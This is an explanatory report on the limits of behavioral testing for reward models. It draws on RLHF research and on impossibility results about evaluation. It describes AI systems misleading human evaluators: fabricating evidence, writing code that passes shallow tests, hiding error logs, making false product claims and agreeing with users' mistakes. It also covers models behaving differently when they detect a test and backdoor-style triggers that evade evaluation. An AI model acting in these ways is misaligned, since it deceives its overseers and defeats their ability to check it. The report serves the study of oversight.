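# Why behavioral tests cannot certify a reward model beyond what its evaluators can judge

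## What does a reward model do, and which outputs can its evaluators judge?

A reward model is trained to score the outputs of another AI system, standing in for human judgment while that system learns. People are slow and expensive, and training a chatbot takes far more judgments than a team of annotators could supply, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and let it score everything else. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses for reward models, such as selecting training data and ranking several candidate answers so that a user receives only the best one.

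People can test a reward model only against judgments that somebody can make. But developers also want scores for outputs that nobody can judge well, such as very long analyses or work beyond expert level. The claim at issue is that no finite set of tests on outputs people can judge well can establish that the model still scores by the intended standard on outputs they can't. If the claim is right, confidence in the model's scores for those harder outputs has to rest on evidence from inside the model or on an assumption about how it generalizes.

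### Training on comparisons

In the standard setup an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that the annotator prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

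Training adjusts the model's weights to make the following loss small on average over all the pairs, where "chosen" is the response the annotator marked:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the model scores one summary at 2.0 and another at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of about 0.82 that the annotator prefers the first summary. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the annotator prefers the other, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores toward each other, more than four times as hard as in the first case. If 82 in 100 annotators prefer the first summary, a difference of about 1.5 minimizes the average loss.

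So the scores encode how often annotators prefer one output to another. A summary's accuracy affects the scores only through the annotators' choices. The absolute size of a score means nothing, because adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the data determine the scores only up to an additive constant.

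### How developers validate a reward model

The simplest check is held-out agreement. Developers set aside some labeled pairs, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. This check is easy to run and catches gross failures, but it is weaker than it looks.

One weakness of accuracy as a measure is that reward models with about the same accuracy can produce language models of quite different quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, treated each in turn as the true standard, and trained language models against the others. Accuracy still correlated positively with the quality of the trained language models.

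The labels are also unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then on some trials secretly showed them the response they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Their choices matched the existing labels in a widely used public dataset only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wu then trained reward models on that dataset with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing one label in ten lowered held-out accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would investigate.

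Benchmarks try to do better by replacing raw preference with answers that are right or wrong. A prominent one is RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts the reward model scores four responses, one right and three wrong, and passes if the right one gets the top score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. What makes a response "right" differs by domain:

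| Domain | Prompts | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge accuracy separately and must agree; the authors spot-check |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Program code tests a constraint such as "answer without the letter u"; the authors check quality by hand |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote over many answers, then a manual check of every item |
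| Safety | 450 | A language model applies written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Construction: the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt; the authors checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Questions with several right answers, which the authors wrote and verified by hand |

When the benchmark was published, the best reward model averaged 84.1% overall and scored 66.3% on precise instruction following. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well the model picked the best of 16 candidate answers on other tasks. The score was a much rougher guide to results from full RLHF training, and Malik and colleagues call good benchmark accuracy a prerequisite for that use but not sufficient.

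The right-hand column of the table matters more here than the scores. Every item is in the benchmark because some person, program or pair of language models could settle it. The factuality labels are the most vulnerable to error, since a mistake shared by both judging models would be recorded as the correct answer. Even if every label were correct, the benchmark would cover only questions that somebody could answer.

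### Intent capture, the evaluator's horizon and certification

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they talk about "human feedback". The oracle reward is what the developers want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the rating an ordinary evaluator gives under time pressure, and the training reward is the automatic score the system learns from. Held-out agreement compares the training reward with the human reward, not with the oracle reward that developers care about.

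A reward model **captures intent** when its scores follow the standard its designers meant, wherever it is used. A model that follows this standard on every output anyone has examined but departs from it on others would not capture intent. This problem hardly arises when the standard is approval itself, as it might be for a birthday poem that only has to please the customer. But a medical summary can misstate the evidence even if every reader likes it, so approval doesn't show that it meets the intended standard.

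The **evaluator's horizon** is the limit beyond which the available evaluators, with their tools and time, cannot reliably judge an output. Outputs inside the horizon are called checkable, and the rest uncheckable. The horizon changes with the evaluators, their tools and their time. An answer to a question about a long story may be outside the horizon for someone with three minutes but well inside it for someone with an afternoon.

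To **certify** a claim is to establish it from the stated evidence without relying on an untested assumption. Anything weaker counts here as evidence or assurance. If experts grade 400 summaries and compare their grades with a reward model's scores, they can certify how the model did on those 400. Extending the result to other summaries of the same kind requires assuming that they resemble the tested ones, and random sampling supports that assumption. Extending it to summaries of a kind no expert can grade requires a much stronger assumption, which sampling can't support because experts couldn't grade the samples.

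In practice outputs fall into three groups.

- Some are checkable now. A computer can run a program against its tests or compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, and a person can read a short email.
- Some are checkable only at great cost or after a delay. A panel of specialists might need weeks to audit one long report, and a ten-year forecast needs ten years. Developers can still check a few of these, so they can at least sample the group.
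- Some are not checkable by anyone available, at any price the developers could pay or within any time that would matter.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic checking currently works well in mathematics and code. For open-ended work, developers fall back on learned reward models and language-model judges, whose scores "remain proxies for the intended objective." Human evaluation gets more expensive as outputs lengthen, and when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. Better tools can extend the range of outputs that evaluators can judge, but that range is always limited.

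The rest of this report uses the example of a reward model that scores summaries of scientific evidence. Its designers want it to give high scores to faithful summaries, which report the right findings, give strong and weak studies the right weight, and don't omit contradictions. When a summary covers five papers, experts can read all five and check it completely. Checking a summary of sixty papers might take a review team months, so experts can check only a handful of such summaries. Nobody can check a summary of two thousand papers.

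A summary of two thousand papers is hard to judge partly because there is so much to read, but also because there are so many findings to compare. Five papers make ten pairs whose findings might conflict, while two thousand make 1,999,000. An expert could still catch a made-up citation or a garbled sentence, and could open twenty of the papers at random. But no available person or team can tell whether the whole summary weighs the evidence correctly, which is what the designers wanted the score to measure. They therefore test the reward model on five-paper summaries and use it on two-thousand-paper ones. The argument against certification starts from the possibility that a reward model could pass every five-paper test either by following the evidence or by predicting what experts would approve.

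### When approval and correctness come apart

The possibility matters only if approval and correctness sometimes differ. To find out whether they do, researchers need a task where they know the correct answers and the evaluators don't. The best-known attempt is the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Its models were small even then, and later work has undermined its main conclusion, so it is now partly of historical interest.

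The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a language model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote code for problems that had an average of 34 hidden tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. The team trained each model with RLHF, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

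The reading task used two alternative reward models, one trained on human verdicts about this kind of argument and the other on general chatbot preferences. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the team instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which resembles how the students checked code.

| Setting | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
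|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, people judging between two options were wrong more than half the time. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained reading model fabricated more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed the hidden ones.

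In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and concluded that the setup was far from ordinary RLHF. The reward models for the reading task never received the story, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The model in training received a story cut so short that about 86–88% of the time it did not contain enough information to work out the answer. The critics fixed these faults for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model with room for the full text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

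This is a serious objection, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, did not repeat the human study, and accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The human measurements also still hold, since careful readers did accept most of the wrong answers in the outputs they were shown. But it no longer follows that a sensibly built RLHF pipeline would have produced those outputs. The repaired run fits the idea of a horizon rather well, because reward and correctness rose together once the reward model had the material it needed to judge an answer.

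*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides later, independent evidence for a gap. It studied a shopping assistant that had private information about a product while the customer could see only the price. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and in 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's probability estimates did not worsen to the same extent, so the training seems to have changed what the assistant claimed more than its ability to judge whether the claims were true.

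That result concerns the system a reward trains, whereas Shapira and colleagues measured reward models directly. They took factual questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken belief to each prompt, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scored response from a larger pool made agreement with the mistake more common, while on the rest it made agreement less common. The researchers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart because they knew which responses were true, which nobody would know for summaries of two thousand papers.

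## Why does passing every behavioral test leave the other verdicts open?

Suppose the designers of the summary scorer collect 10,000 summaries, each covering five papers, and experts check every summary against its papers. Two candidate reward models give identical scores on every summary, and those scores always match the experts' verdicts. One model is **truth-tracking**, meaning it scores by the intended standard, here faithfulness to the evidence. The other is **approval-predicting**, meaning it scores by what the evaluators would approve. The two standards agree on these summaries because experts who have read all five papers approve the faithful summaries and reject the rest.

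Suppose both models score a summary of two thousand papers that omits a contradiction between two drug trials. The truth-tracking model lowers its score for the omission. The approval-predicting model bases its score on the experts' likely reaction after they have checked what they can. They might read the summary and open twenty of the papers at random, in which case the chance that they open both trials is about 1 in 10,500 (190 pairs out of 1,999,000). They would almost certainly approve the summary, so this model gives it a high score.

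In practice the designers have one reward model and can't tell from the 10,000 results which description fits it. Philosophers call this **underdetermination**, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. A behavioral test compares a reward model's score with a judgment that evaluators can reliably make, so it covers only checkable outputs.
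2. If developers use a reward model on uncheckable outputs, it captures intent only if its scores follow the intended standard there too.
3. For any finite set of tests that a truth-tracking reward model would pass, some other possible reward model would get the same results and depart from the intended standard on uncheckable outputs.
4. Test results can't favor one of two hypotheses over the other if both predict those results equally well.
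5. Certification can't rest on an untested assumption.

Therefore, passing a finite set of behavioral tests can't certify that a reward model captures intent when developers use it on uncheckable outputs.

This conclusion applies only to models that pass, since a single clear failure on a checkable output shows that a model does not capture intent. The argument also does not show that any particular reward model predicts approval, because the designers of a truth-tracking model would face the same uncertainty.

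Premises 2 and 5 follow from the definitions of intent capture and certification. Premise 1 does too, although people can disagree about how far better tools would extend the evaluator's horizon. Premise 4 is a claim about probability.

Premise 3 is easy to satisfy. A truth-tracking model with an added rule that doubles the score of any summary covering more than a thousand papers would still pass every five-paper test. This model is not a concern, because there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce it. The approval-predicting model is a more serious rival because the training data are records of what evaluators approved.

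Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show mathematically how approval can become the better fit. Their evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run seems better given that belief. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A log with no errors might mean that the assistant did nothing, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If the evaluator interprets clean logs optimistically, they prefer the run that hid the error. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns how good each run looks to the evaluator. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their beliefs.

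Truth and approval fit the training labels equally well if experts fully checked every summary, but approval fits better if some labels came from people rating summaries beyond what they could judge.

To get from the test results to a claim about long summaries, the designers need a **bridge assumption**, a premise that links tested cases to untested or uncheckable ones and that the tests do not themselves establish. Software testers worked out the logic of this decades ago. Bernot (1991), in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, held that nobody can assess a set of tests without two other things: hypotheses about the program, and an "oracle", meaning a procedure that decides whether the program behaved correctly on each test. With H for the hypotheses, the tests are good enough if

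H + success on the tests ⟹ the program is correct.

The more a tester assumes, the fewer tests the tester needs. Assuming at the outset that the program is correct removes the need for any tests, while a tester who assumes very little may have to run every possible case, and there are usually infinitely many. Bernot also inferred from the formula that if an incorrect program passes the tests, H was false.

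For the summary scorer, the oracle is the expert panel and H might be "a model that follows the evidence across five papers also follows it across two thousand". H may well be true, but the tests can't establish it, because the approval-predicting model would pass all 10,000 of them and make H false.

### Why the odds stay where they were

Bayes' rule gives premise 4 an exact form. It says how test results should change the odds between two hypotheses:

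P(truth | results) / P(approval | results) = [P(results | truth) / P(results | approval)] × [P(truth) / P(approval)]

The last bracket holds the prior odds, the odds before anyone ran the tests. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results were under each hypothesis. Both models were certain to pass all 10,000 tests, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

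The tests are still of some use. Suppose the designers start with a 60% probability that their model is truth-tracking, 20% that it is approval-predicting, and 20% that it scores by something cruder, such as length.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Chance of passing all 10,000 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Approval-predicting | 20% | 100% | 25% |
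| Something cruder | 20% | close to 0 | close to 0 |

Passing the tests raises the probability of truth-tracking from 60% to 75% because it rules out the crude alternative. But the odds of truth-tracking against approval-predicting stay at three to one, and testing on another million five-paper summaries would not raise the 75%. The starting probabilities must come from elsewhere, such as a view about which kinds of scorer are likely to result from training.

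Occasional random slips by the experts don't change this. If 3% of their verdicts are slips, both hypotheses predict the same mismatches at the same rate, so the ratio is still 1. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the general point that no rule using only observed behavior can separate hypotheses that give identical distributions over the test data, though behavioral tests can still find real failures.

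A ratio of exactly 1, however, assumes that the people whose approval the model predicts are as careful as the people running the tests. Suppose the training labels came from hurried annotators who miss a fault in one of every hundred short summaries. A careful audit of 10,000 summaries would then find about 100 cases where approval and faithfulness differ, and a model that had learned the annotators' habits would fail them. Shapira and colleagues found this kind of failure in some reward models, which favor answers that repeat a user's mistake. Careful audits are therefore worth doing, but they cannot expose a model that predicts the approval of the most careful evaluators available, because those evaluators are right about checkable outputs.

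Near ties are also a problem, even where researchers have far more data than any reward-model developer. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) studied 20 neural networks for vision as candidate models of how people perceive similarity. They used 4.5 million human judgments of which of three photographs was the odd one out, and fitted each network to them by learning a linear transformation of its internal features. Several networks then predicted people's choices almost as well as the variation between people allows, and none was clearly best.

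Nobody knows which network, if any, works the way human vision does, so the researchers set up a test where they knew the answer. They used one fitted network in place of the human participants to simulate choices, with about as much noise as human choices have. They then refitted all 20 networks from scratch to the simulated choices and checked which one best predicted choices about new images. If good prediction identifies the right mechanism, the network that generated the data should predict best. They repeated this with each network as the generator and with datasets of many sizes.

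With 100,000 simulated judgments, the comparison correctly identified the network that had generated them less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it was still right less than 80% of the time, while guessing would be right 5% of the time. It repeatedly picked one network for data that others had generated. When the researchers restricted how freely each network could adapt, the comparison identified the generator more often, but the networks predicted real people less well.

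The figures depend on which networks are compared. With ten more candidates, accuracy levelled off near 70%. Better data could also reveal differences between these vision networks, so the problem is milder than with the two reward models. Still, the study shows that excellent predictions on held-out data can lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. As one remedy, Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the candidates disagree most. This suits vision research, where anyone can say which of three photographs looks out of place, but the outputs that best separate the two reward models are very long summaries, which nobody can grade.

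### Sampling error, untested inputs and missing reference judgments

Someone might distrust a reward model with a perfect test record for several reasons, and more testing helps with only some of them.

The most ordinary worry is sampling error. The designers may have happened to draw five-paper summaries that the model handles well. If they drew 100 at random and the model passed all 100, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3% of such summaries. After 10,000 passes, the limit drops to about 0.03%. Statisticians understand this uncertainty well, and the designers can reduce it by paying for more grading.

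Passing every test also leaves open how well a reward model will score kinds of input that nobody tested. If all 10,000 summaries were sampled at random from medicine, the results are weak evidence of how well the model will score summaries of economics. Reward models with similar test results can differ a good deal on new material. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes to score summaries of Reddit posts. The 25 came from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, each fine-tuned five times with different seeds. At the smallest size, the models averaged 65.8% accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of just 0.3 percentage points. Yet at every size, when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the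 time. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

That result differs from the horizon problem because a person can read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it and say which summary is better. Developers can collect the disputed summaries, have people grade them, and add the grades to the test set. They can do the same for economics papers. This costs money and will always leave some topic uncovered, but each new test reduces the doubt.

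For some inputs, no trustworthy reference judgment exists. More tests on these inputs don't help, because nobody could grade them. The developers could still ask experts for opinions, but they would then be measuring agreement with the experts' impressions, which a model that predicts approval would also achieve.

Lang and colleagues show that designers can sometimes correct for what the experts can't see, provided they know exactly what the evaluator believes after every observation. In those cases, they can recover the intended standard from the feedback, up to an additive constant. In other realistic cases "irreducible ambiguity" remains, even with that knowledge, because several incompatible standards would have produced the same feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for removing the ambiguity, which is that the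 model of the evaluator's beliefs is complete. This holds, for instance, if those beliefs together linearly cover every combination of features that can occur in the environment. Designers who rely on this result are making a bridge assumption, and it is a rather demanding one for a panel of experts facing two thousand papers.

### What scores on uncheckable outputs can still reveal

Developers can observe a reward model's scores even when they cannot check them. They can run the model on a summary of two thousand papers just as they run it on a short one, so long as the text fits into the model's input, and they can collect as many scores as they like. But if the model returns a score of 3.1, they have no correct verdict to compare it with.

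Software engineers call this the oracle problem, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) defines as the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026) likewise describes two separate difficulties, the lack of a formal target to measure errors against and the impossibility of identifying a system's goals from its behavior.

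Even without a standard to check them against, a reward model's scores for long summaries carry some information, because the developers can compare them with the expert evaluators' opinions, however unreliable. Suppose the experts are right about 80% of long summaries. A truth-tracking model would then agree with them 80% of the time, and its chance of agreeing on 50 summaries in a row would be about 1 in 70,000. An approval-predicting model would agree on all 50, so perfect agreement would shift the odds heavily toward approval-predicting. Nobody can measure the experts' actual accuracy, but with any substantial error rate, perfect agreement on enough summaries would have the same effect. If the experts were never wrong, both models would always agree with them, but then the summaries would not be beyond what the experts can judge.

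Disagreement between the reward model and the experts is much harder to interpret. It rules out a perfect predictor of approval, but the model might have disagreed because it detected a contradiction the experts missed, because it favors long summaries, or because it predicts approval poorly for documents unlike its training data. It might also follow the evidence up to fifty papers and judge by style beyond that. All of these hypotheses predict some disagreement, and several fit a perfect record on five-paper summaries. To choose between them, someone would have to find out whether the model or the experts were right about the long summary.

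Developers can also compare the reward model's scores with one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. If a model's outputs violate that relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Over 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner who could not judge either rating could still see that they cannot both be right. In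 another test, an older language model was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

The summary scorer allows similar checks. Its score should stay the same if the designers reorder the reference list, and it should fall if they delete a passage reporting a contradiction they already know about. The deletion is the more useful check because the experts might never have noticed it, so a model that predicts their approval could fail the check. The designers know which of the two long summaries is better because they made the change themselves, but they can only plant or remove faults they know of.

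Failing a consistency check therefore proves that a reward model has made an error, but passing one is weak evidence that it is correct. A reward model that predicted expert approval could give the same score however a reference list was ordered, since the experts don't care about the order either.

### The same doubt about deceptive models

A similar argument in AI safety grew out of concern about deception. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in 2023 that behavioral tests are much better at measuring what a model can do than at showing whether it is aligned. Developers can train a model on a task and see how well it performs, and a model would find it hard to hide an ability during such training. But a model that recognizes a test of its intentions can behave well until the test is over. Hubinger went through the main types of evaluation and named the assumption on which each depends, much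 as Bernot had asked software testers to do. For example, running a model on a fixed set of questions is trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming the evaluation, and its answers can't establish whether it is. Hubinger also wanted developers to show that they understand what sort of model they have trained and why they got it, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to measure such understanding.

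The argument about reward models requires weaker assumptions than this. A reward model that predicts approval applies the same rule everywhere, and the rule gives the right answer on outputs that experts can check. The model does this without deceiving anyone or having to recognize a test, so someone who thinks deceptive AI is far-fetched could still accept the argument.

Hubinger came closer to this version in his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He wrote that overseeing a system smarter than its overseers is hard because "you have no way of obtaining ground truth". He also wanted models to behave well "for the right reasons", since only then could developers expect good behavior in situations they can't check. At the time, he thought people could still judge existing models' behavior by reading transcripts, with some help from other models when the transcripts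 were long.

He placed some hope in **internal evidence**, which comes from a model's weights, activations or training history instead of its outputs. He argued that as models become more capable, they can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it is less clear that they get better at not thinking about it while acting.

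## What do the formal impossibility results prove, and what do they assume?

Three papers from 2026 turn versions of this doubt into theorems about testing AI systems, and older work proves related results about reward functions. Most of the proofs compare two candidates that look the same in testing but differ in use. In some proofs, the tests miss the difference because the system can recognize a test, and in others because the tests rarely or never reach the bad cases. A reward model only reads an output and returns a score, so it isn't obvious which of these results apply to it.

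### Systems that can recognize a test

Santos-Grueiro considers an evaluator who questions an AI system under a fixed protocol. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response given the conversation so far. Its responses may also depend on a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the format of the prompts. Santos-Grueiro calls this evaluation awareness, though the system need not understand that anyone is testing it.

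The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behavior on only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible policies include some that depend on the signal.
- At least two possible policies agree on every tested conversation and disagree on some others.

Under these assumptions, no test that follows the protocol can distinguish the two policies. The probability of a test transcript depends on how likely the evaluator is to send each prompt and how likely the policy is to give each response, averaged over the values of the signal. Each tested response is equally likely under both policies, so each transcript is too. A pass therefore identifies only an equivalence class, the set of all policies that would have produced the same test data.

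Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two agents that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails line the bridge. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, while the second takes the safe path when it sees dense guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both pass every test, but only half the layouts in deployment have guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply when its prompts explicitly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently without that signal. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a policy, but not that training produces one when it isn't designed to.

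The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which stipulates that a misleading twin exists. It doesn't need the second assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and allows that inductive biases or other constraints could determine behavior outside the tests.

A companion result is more useful to testers. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the signal and whether the system is in testing or deployment, with the two equally likely. Let V be the total variation distance between the system's responses in the two settings, meaning the largest gap in the probability of any set of responses. If the setting can affect the responses only through the signal, then

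V ≤ √(2I)

If I = 0.005, V is at most 0.1. Testers who make their tests hard to recognize therefore limit how much behavior can change after testing.

### Failures that tests rarely reach

A system can also pass because the tests seldom include the inputs it fails on. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly in dry weather and sell to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

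In the formal version, an input contains a trigger with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input contains a trigger, in which case its outputs always show that it is unsafe. The evaluator wants to estimate the deployment risk, the average loss in deployment on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger.

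A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that all m inputs miss the trigger. In that case the evaluator sees the same data from both models. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so any single estimate is wrong by at least half that gap for at least one of the models. The remaining factor of one half is there because the evaluator can guess the right model half the time.

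Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a thousand and in half of deployment inputs, with L = 1. The chance that 150 tests all miss it is 0.999^150, or about 0.861. The bound is therefore 0.125 × 0.861, or about 0.108.

| Test inputs | Chance of never meeting the trigger | Lower bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 86% | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.006 |

An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once needs about ln(20)/0.001 ≈ 3,000 inputs. The bound is also loose. Suppose the safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5. If no trigger has appeared after 150 tests, the best strategy is to report a risk of about 0.23. The worst-case expected error of this strategy is also about 0.23.

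An adaptive evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier results, and can go beyond the usual test set. In the car example, that evaluator could simply drive to where it snows. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A randomly chosen hash function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Whatever input the evaluator tries next then has probability ε of being one, so m queries find a trigger with probability at most mε. The resulting bound is

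(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this comes to about 0.0002, roughly 500 times smaller than the passive bound. Triggers scattered this way are on average just as rare in deployment as in testing, so the model poses little risk there. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't make the rare case common in deployment, which would require someone to hold privileged information.

Srivastava's cryptographic theorem uses a function f that is infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair of strings, and is a trigger if applying f to the second string gives the first. Whoever controls deployment holds the key and can make every input a trigger, so δ = 1. An efficient evaluator who has neither the key nor any way to compute f has almost no chance of finding a trigger. The theorem fails if the evaluator can compute f, because they could then pick any second string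 and calculate the matching first one. This setup fits deliberate sabotage better than an accident of training, and Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models hide such conditions.

Srivastava also considers an evaluator with access to the model's internals, through a **probe**, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. Let γ be the probe's detection rate on triggers plus its rate of correctly clearing other inputs, minus 1. The stated white-box bound is that

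m ≥ (18 / (γ²t²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from testing, and as many from deployment, are enough to estimate deployment risk to within t, except with probability η. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, with t = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is about 15,400 samples of each. The rarity of the trigger no longer appears in the formula.

The proof of this bound wrongly leaves out how many inputs the probe flags when it corrects for the probe's mistakes. Suppose one input in ten is a trigger, with loss 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. With the same 90% probe, the printed estimator converges to a risk of about 0.012, but the true risk is 0.1. The error looks fixable, because the data still determine both losses, but a corrected bound would need a different sample size. Any version of the bound also assumes that someone knows how accurate the probe is.

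### What could link the tests to deployment

Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, considers an auditor who wants to certify that a system's deployment risk is below some limit. Suppose deployment includes bad situations that the tests never reach, and nothing restricts how the system may behave there. An unsafe policy can then copy a safe one in every situation the auditor can reach and fail in the others. If the tests instead reach the bad situations with probability ε, the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε episodes for a fixed chance of detecting the problem, which matches the scaling in Srivastava's passive case.

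Liu concludes that test transcripts, logs, red-team results (from deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and preference scores can support a deployment certificate only together with a bridge assumption. The paper names three kinds and leaves room for others:

- **Support expansion** brings the situations that matter within reach of the tests. For the summary scorer, the designers would have to test much longer summaries.
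- **Structural restrictions** rule out policies that behave well where tested and badly elsewhere. An example would be a guarantee that the scorer applies the same rule at every length.
- **Trusted non-behavioral evidence** comes from something other than the system's outputs, which would include internal evidence if the designers had good reason to trust it.

Without an assumption that links tested cases to untested ones, the uncertainty about the failure rate is sometimes easy to quantify. *agent-risk* (2026) analyzes a system whose behavior depends only on a recorded cue and on chance. The probability of a failure in deployment then lies between c and c + u, where c is the contribution from cues seen in testing and u is the share of deployment inputs with untested cues. Suppose that a scorer's chance of failing depends only on a summary's length, that the tested lengths contribute 1 percentage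 point to the overall failure rate, and that 30% of the summaries in deployment are longer than any tested one. The true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 31%. More tests at the same lengths would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not reduce the 30 points of uncertainty from the longer summaries.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

The theorems so far concern tests of a system's behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead examines how much human feedback can reveal about a reward function. In its setting, an agent moves among a finite number of states and earns a reward for each move. Annotators compare whole runs, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that they prefer one run to another based on the runs' total rewards.

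Even unlimited comparisons leave the reward function ambiguous in two ways. First, a reward function can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it. This is harmless because the amounts cancel over a whole run, apart from a constant that is the same for every run, so neither the comparisons nor the best policy changes. Second, the rewards for moves that no run can reach during data collection can take any value.

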